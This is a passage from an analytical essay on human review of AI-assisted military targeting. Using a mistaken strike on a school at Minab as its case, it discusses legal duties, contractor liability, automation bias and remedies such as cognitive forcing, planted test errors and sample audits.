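| Additional Protocol I | Binding on states that have joined | Yes, through duties that apply to any attack |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system |
| AI memorandum (January 2026) | Binding within the Pentagon | Yes, chiefly to promote its use |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
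| UN expert group | Talks, under a weapons treaty | No |
| General Assembly resolution (2024) | Not binding | Yes |

The binding rules that protect civilians from bad algorithmic advice are mostly general ones, written decades before this software existed. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a new treaty, but given relations between the major powers, they suggest putting the same requirements into national military manuals instead.

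### What developers and data owners owe

Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, a group that doesn't obviously include an engineer at a software company. But an engineer who decides that frequent changes of phone should raise a person's score has helped to decide whom the military will attack. If Wolf is right that verification covers the choice of method and features, the state has to make sure that someone makes those choices carefully, even when it hires a contractor.

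Criminal liability would be hard to establish, since an engineer who makes a careless choice usually doesn't intend or know of a particular crime. Civil claims face obstacles too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter's escape hatch, the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. It is uncertain how courts would apply this test to software that ranks targets.

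The last condition is a sensible minimum moral duty for developers. Palantir may be right that it was not responsible for the data behind the Minab strike. But if a company knows that users expect its product to perform a check that it doesn't, it should tell them, on the screen as well as in the contract. It should also show the military how the system performed in tests under the conditions in which people will use it, because a system that is 95 per cent accurate overall could be only 60 per cent accurate at night.

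Data owners have a different responsibility, because the software can't recover information that they never recorded. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss argues that decision-makers need to understand how intelligence analysis works to comply with the law. They can do so only if each record shows where its information came from, when someone last checked it and how sure the analyst was. Data owners also need a way to receive corrections and pass them to every system that has copied the record. Otherwise a correction may never reach the target list, as happened at Minab.

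## What makes human review more than a formality?

Several specialists approved the target at Minab, so requiring one more approval might not have saved the school. A reviewer can catch a mistake only if she has time to look for it and sees evidence that could reveal it.

### How much time does a reviewer have?

If 20 people review targets for 12 hours, they have 240 hours between them, which allows 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and under 3 minutes for 5,000. The staffing is illustrative, based on the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell. The target counts are Manson's figures for what Maven could process in a day before and after it had language models.

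Reviewers may have more time than this in practice. At the 2026 Iran campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, the same 20 people would have 42 minutes for each strike, less any time they spent on targets they rejected. Staffs also prepare many targets long before a war. If 900 of the 1,000 targets needed only a five-minute check that nothing had changed, those checks would take 75 hours and leave 99 minutes for each of the 100 new targets. However, the record for the school at Minab was old, so nobody could safely skip the five-minute check.

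People may not use the time they have. The artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" may be one example, and GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the pace is eroding the military's ability to cross-check. The targeter is one man, and Manson's account doesn't establish how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. But Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found something similar among users of language models, who spent less and less time scrutinising results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

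At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. What happened at Minab supports their warning. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment.

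### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

An analyst could label an image before the software marks it with a yellow box. Wrong advice then can't influence her first judgement, and the record shows whether she later changed her mind. Over time, the record would also show how often she is right on her own, which engineers need to know before training software to send her the right cases.

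The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* proposes it for accountants but leaves open whether it reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some reason to worry about reinforcement. It examined 206 answers from 27 people who had at first disagreed with an AI. The odds that they would adopt the AI's answer were 42 per cent lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, even after allowing for whether each side was right. Such confidence leads people to reject good advice as well as bad.

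Recording a judgement first doesn't stop people from drifting towards the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and it influenced them more under time pressure. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a 2022 study that also found AI had more influence when time was short. Recording a judgement first may therefore help least when reviewers have only three minutes.

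An unaided look also takes time that the software was meant to save. If each look takes five minutes, 1,000 targets would take 83 of the staff's 240 hours. Nobody could look through all the raw imagery first, so a staff would have to reserve unaided looks for the final identification, or for a random tenth of cases.

### Forcing people to stop and think

Recording an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes someone think before continuing. Checklists and compulsory delays are others. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 American adults recruited online.

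Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

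| | No AI | Advice with an explanation | The same, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72 per cent to 67, so forcing may also have led people to reject some good advice. That could be an acceptable trade-off when a wrong answer means bombing a clinic.

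Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions, so choosing first was not clearly better than a simple delay. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A busy staff would probably dislike them too, and might press for a way to switch them off. A 30-second wait on each of 5,000 targets would take about 42 hours of reviewers' time.

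A later test suggests that the content of an interruption matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not add to mental effort. Asking both kinds may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more useful, so a staff's preferences may be a poor guide to which questions work.

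### Looking for evidence against the target

Targeting staff often need to question the assumption that a building still serves the purpose listed in its record. A reviewer could ask what she would expect to see if the building were a school, and whether anyone had looked for it. Playground markings are much more likely at a school than at a barracks, so finding them should change her mind, but finding another copy of the database entry should not.

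The support from Ghosh and colleagues is indirect, because their participants questioned a plan's assumptions but did not search for new facts. If such a search takes half an hour per target, as assumed for Minab, 20 people could cover 1,000 targets in about three working days. Someone who did not propose the target should probably do the search, because the proposer has a reason to find no problems with it.

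The search will also raise false doubts, since almost any site has something odd about it. A staff could agree beforehand which findings send a target back, such as signs of a school or clinic, so that reviewers don't ignore those findings or argue over trivial ones like a parked car.

### Explanations, sources and dates

Explaining a recommendation often fails to help people spot a bad one, as it did in the meal experiment. Showing people the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not help significantly either. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment shows only that explanations gave little protection, not that they made matters worse. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't check its content. Berger and colleagues suggested that explanations may work better with feedback.

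The source and age of a fact are more useful to a reviewer than a figure such as "92 per cent confidence", because she can check them. If she reads "Military site, from a 2015 satellite image", she has a reason to order a new image. The date has to be when someone observed the site. Staff reviewed the building at Minab several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date could have made an old fact look new.

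There is little evidence on whether showing people an AI's inputs improves their review. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, describes a study of trust in military AI, and a reader commented on his post that people generally trusted AI more in strike scenarios when they could see its inputs. Greater trust is an improvement only if people trust good sources more and bad ones less.

Recording sources takes work, and many old records will lack them. Showing every detail would also add to information overload. Software could instead highlight only facts older than a limit the commander sets. Palantir's re-review tools, added after Minab, may do part of this.

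### An owner for each check

At Minab, apparently nobody had to confirm that the record was current. A headquarters could attach a name to each check, so that the file shows who confirmed a building's use, when, and from what evidence. If a field were empty, the target would not go forward.

No experiment seems to have tested this on a targeting staff. The closest evidence comes from Skitka's students, who made more errors if they felt the computer had taken over responsibility for a task. That is only a correlation, and people who feel responsible may be more careful anyway.

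The person responsible for a decision needs enough time to review it and the authority to reject a target. An officer who had to confirm 1,000 records in a 12-hour shift would have about 43 seconds for each. Putting her name on the file would do little to improve the check.

### Planting known errors

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could test its reviewers in the same way by adding false targets, such as a known clinic labelled as a barracks, to the list they review.

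If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured detection rate is 60 per cent, though with so few tests her true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. Pooling results across the staff would give a more precise average. Planting errors may also keep people alert, since they tend to miss more errors when an aid has almost always been right.

Errors planted in a target list to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who learn to spot clinics with crude labels may still miss a school with an outdated one. The extra work is small, since 20 false targets add 2 per cent to a list of 1,000, but someone could attack one of them by mistake. Headquarters could avoid this by running the tests in exercises, or on copies of real lists that are not connected to any weapon.

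### Auditing a sample

Auditors can recheck a random sample of approved targets more thoroughly than reviewers could check them all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approved targets are wrong. If auditors spend 30 hours examining 60 targets, half an hour on each, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50.

Auditors could find no errors in their sample even if nearly 50 targets on the list were wrong. If only ten were wrong, they would need to examine about 260 targets, which takes 130 hours, to have the same chance of catching at least one error. These figures assume that auditors recognise every error they examine, which requires evidence the first reviewers didn't have, such as new images or reports from people nearby.

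An audit before an attack can save people at the sites it examines, while one done afterwards can protect only people at later sites but gives reviewers feedback they rarely get. Auditors should also sample rejected targets, because otherwise they won't learn how many good recommendations the staff is turning down.

Most tests of these remedies, where there are any, have used civilians.

| Remedy | Evidence from military people | Evidence from civilians |
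|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | All the West Point cadets did this, so there was no comparison | Online adults |
| Cognitive forcing | None known | Online adults; people reviewing AI writing plans |
| Explanations | None known | Online adults, among others |
| Sources and dates | None known on accuracy | None known on accuracy |
| Named owner | None known | Indirect, from Skitka's students |
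| Contrary evidence | None known | Indirect, from people reviewing AI writing plans |
| Planted errors | None known | In use at airports |
| Sample audits | None known | None known for targeting |

Officers may take more care over command decisions than online volunteers take over a question about lunch, but they also work longer hours, under orders and sometimes under fire. The civilian results are a reason to test the remedies on military staffs, but they do not show how much the remedies would help there.

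### Limiting the system and training its users

Reviewers would have less to catch if fewer bad recommendations reached them. CSET recommended in 2025 that commanders decide in advance when, where and for what purposes staff may use a decision-support system. Software tends to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. A commander might therefore let the system propose vehicles as targets in open country but not buildings in a city where it has never been tested, even though she would miss some real targets as a result.

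CSET also urges users to ask whether the data support a system's conclusions. Combat data are scarce, and deception or sensor placement can skew them. A program may find no launchers in a valley only because no drone has flown there.

CSET recommends that people involved in lethal operations train thoroughly and then take an examination for a formal qualification. Units would need regular certification, and each would have a Responsible AI Officer to record errors and near misses, much as safety officers do now. This officer could spot a recurring fault but would not replace the person who checks a particular building.

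These proposals are sensible but come from analysis rather than trials. Training alone may not be enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interruptions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. Kahn and colleagues report that a draft text from the UN's expert group calls for measures against automation bias, but states are still trying to determine which methods work best.

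### When is slower review worth the delay?

All these checks take time, and delay can also lead to deaths. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, a careful review that ends after the rockets land is too late to protect the people there. A side that waits may also lose surprise or let the enemy move first.

Suppose 2 of every 100 suspected mobile launchers are really lorries, and a ten-minute check catches one of the two. If a third of the launchers drive off in those ten minutes, the check prevents one wrong strike but lets about 33 real launchers escape. If the targets are fixed buildings, the same check takes only staff time. The delay is therefore much easier to justify for buildings, where civilians are also hardest to see.

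The objection that there is too little time for review is strongest in air defence, where a crew may have about a minute. Useful review there has to happen beforehand, when engineers test the software against false alarms and commanders decide when it may fire automatically. The objection also partly applies to troops under attack, though even they may have time to ask one quick question about who else is in the building. The legal duty to verify a target varies with the time available, because it requires what is feasible.

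The time that software saves can also be used for more careful review. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley told Congress in May that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region "from weeks to hours", but gave no accuracy figures (Stanley, 2026). If that is right, adding a few hours of checks would still leave the process much faster than before. Three officers who served on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division make a similar point in an article for the Modern War Institute. With AI, their staff wrote three complete operations orders during a training exercise, each in about 23 hours, and the officers most valued the time this freed for thinking. This is their own account, and it has no comparison group.

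Human review may add little when the software is better than the reviewer and its mistakes are easy to fix. The best program in the third DASH experiment outperformed military planners, although Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't typically cover the kind of scenario used. A commander could reasonably let software check fuel and timings, and leave her officers to concentrate on choosing targets.

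If reviewers have doubts about 30 of the 1,000 buildings targeted in an opening strike, the commander can hold back those 30 and launch the other 970 on time. Planners may object that they can't wait, because the enemy will scatter once the attack begins. That is a good reason to launch most of the strikes together, but it doesn't require every target to be in the first wave.
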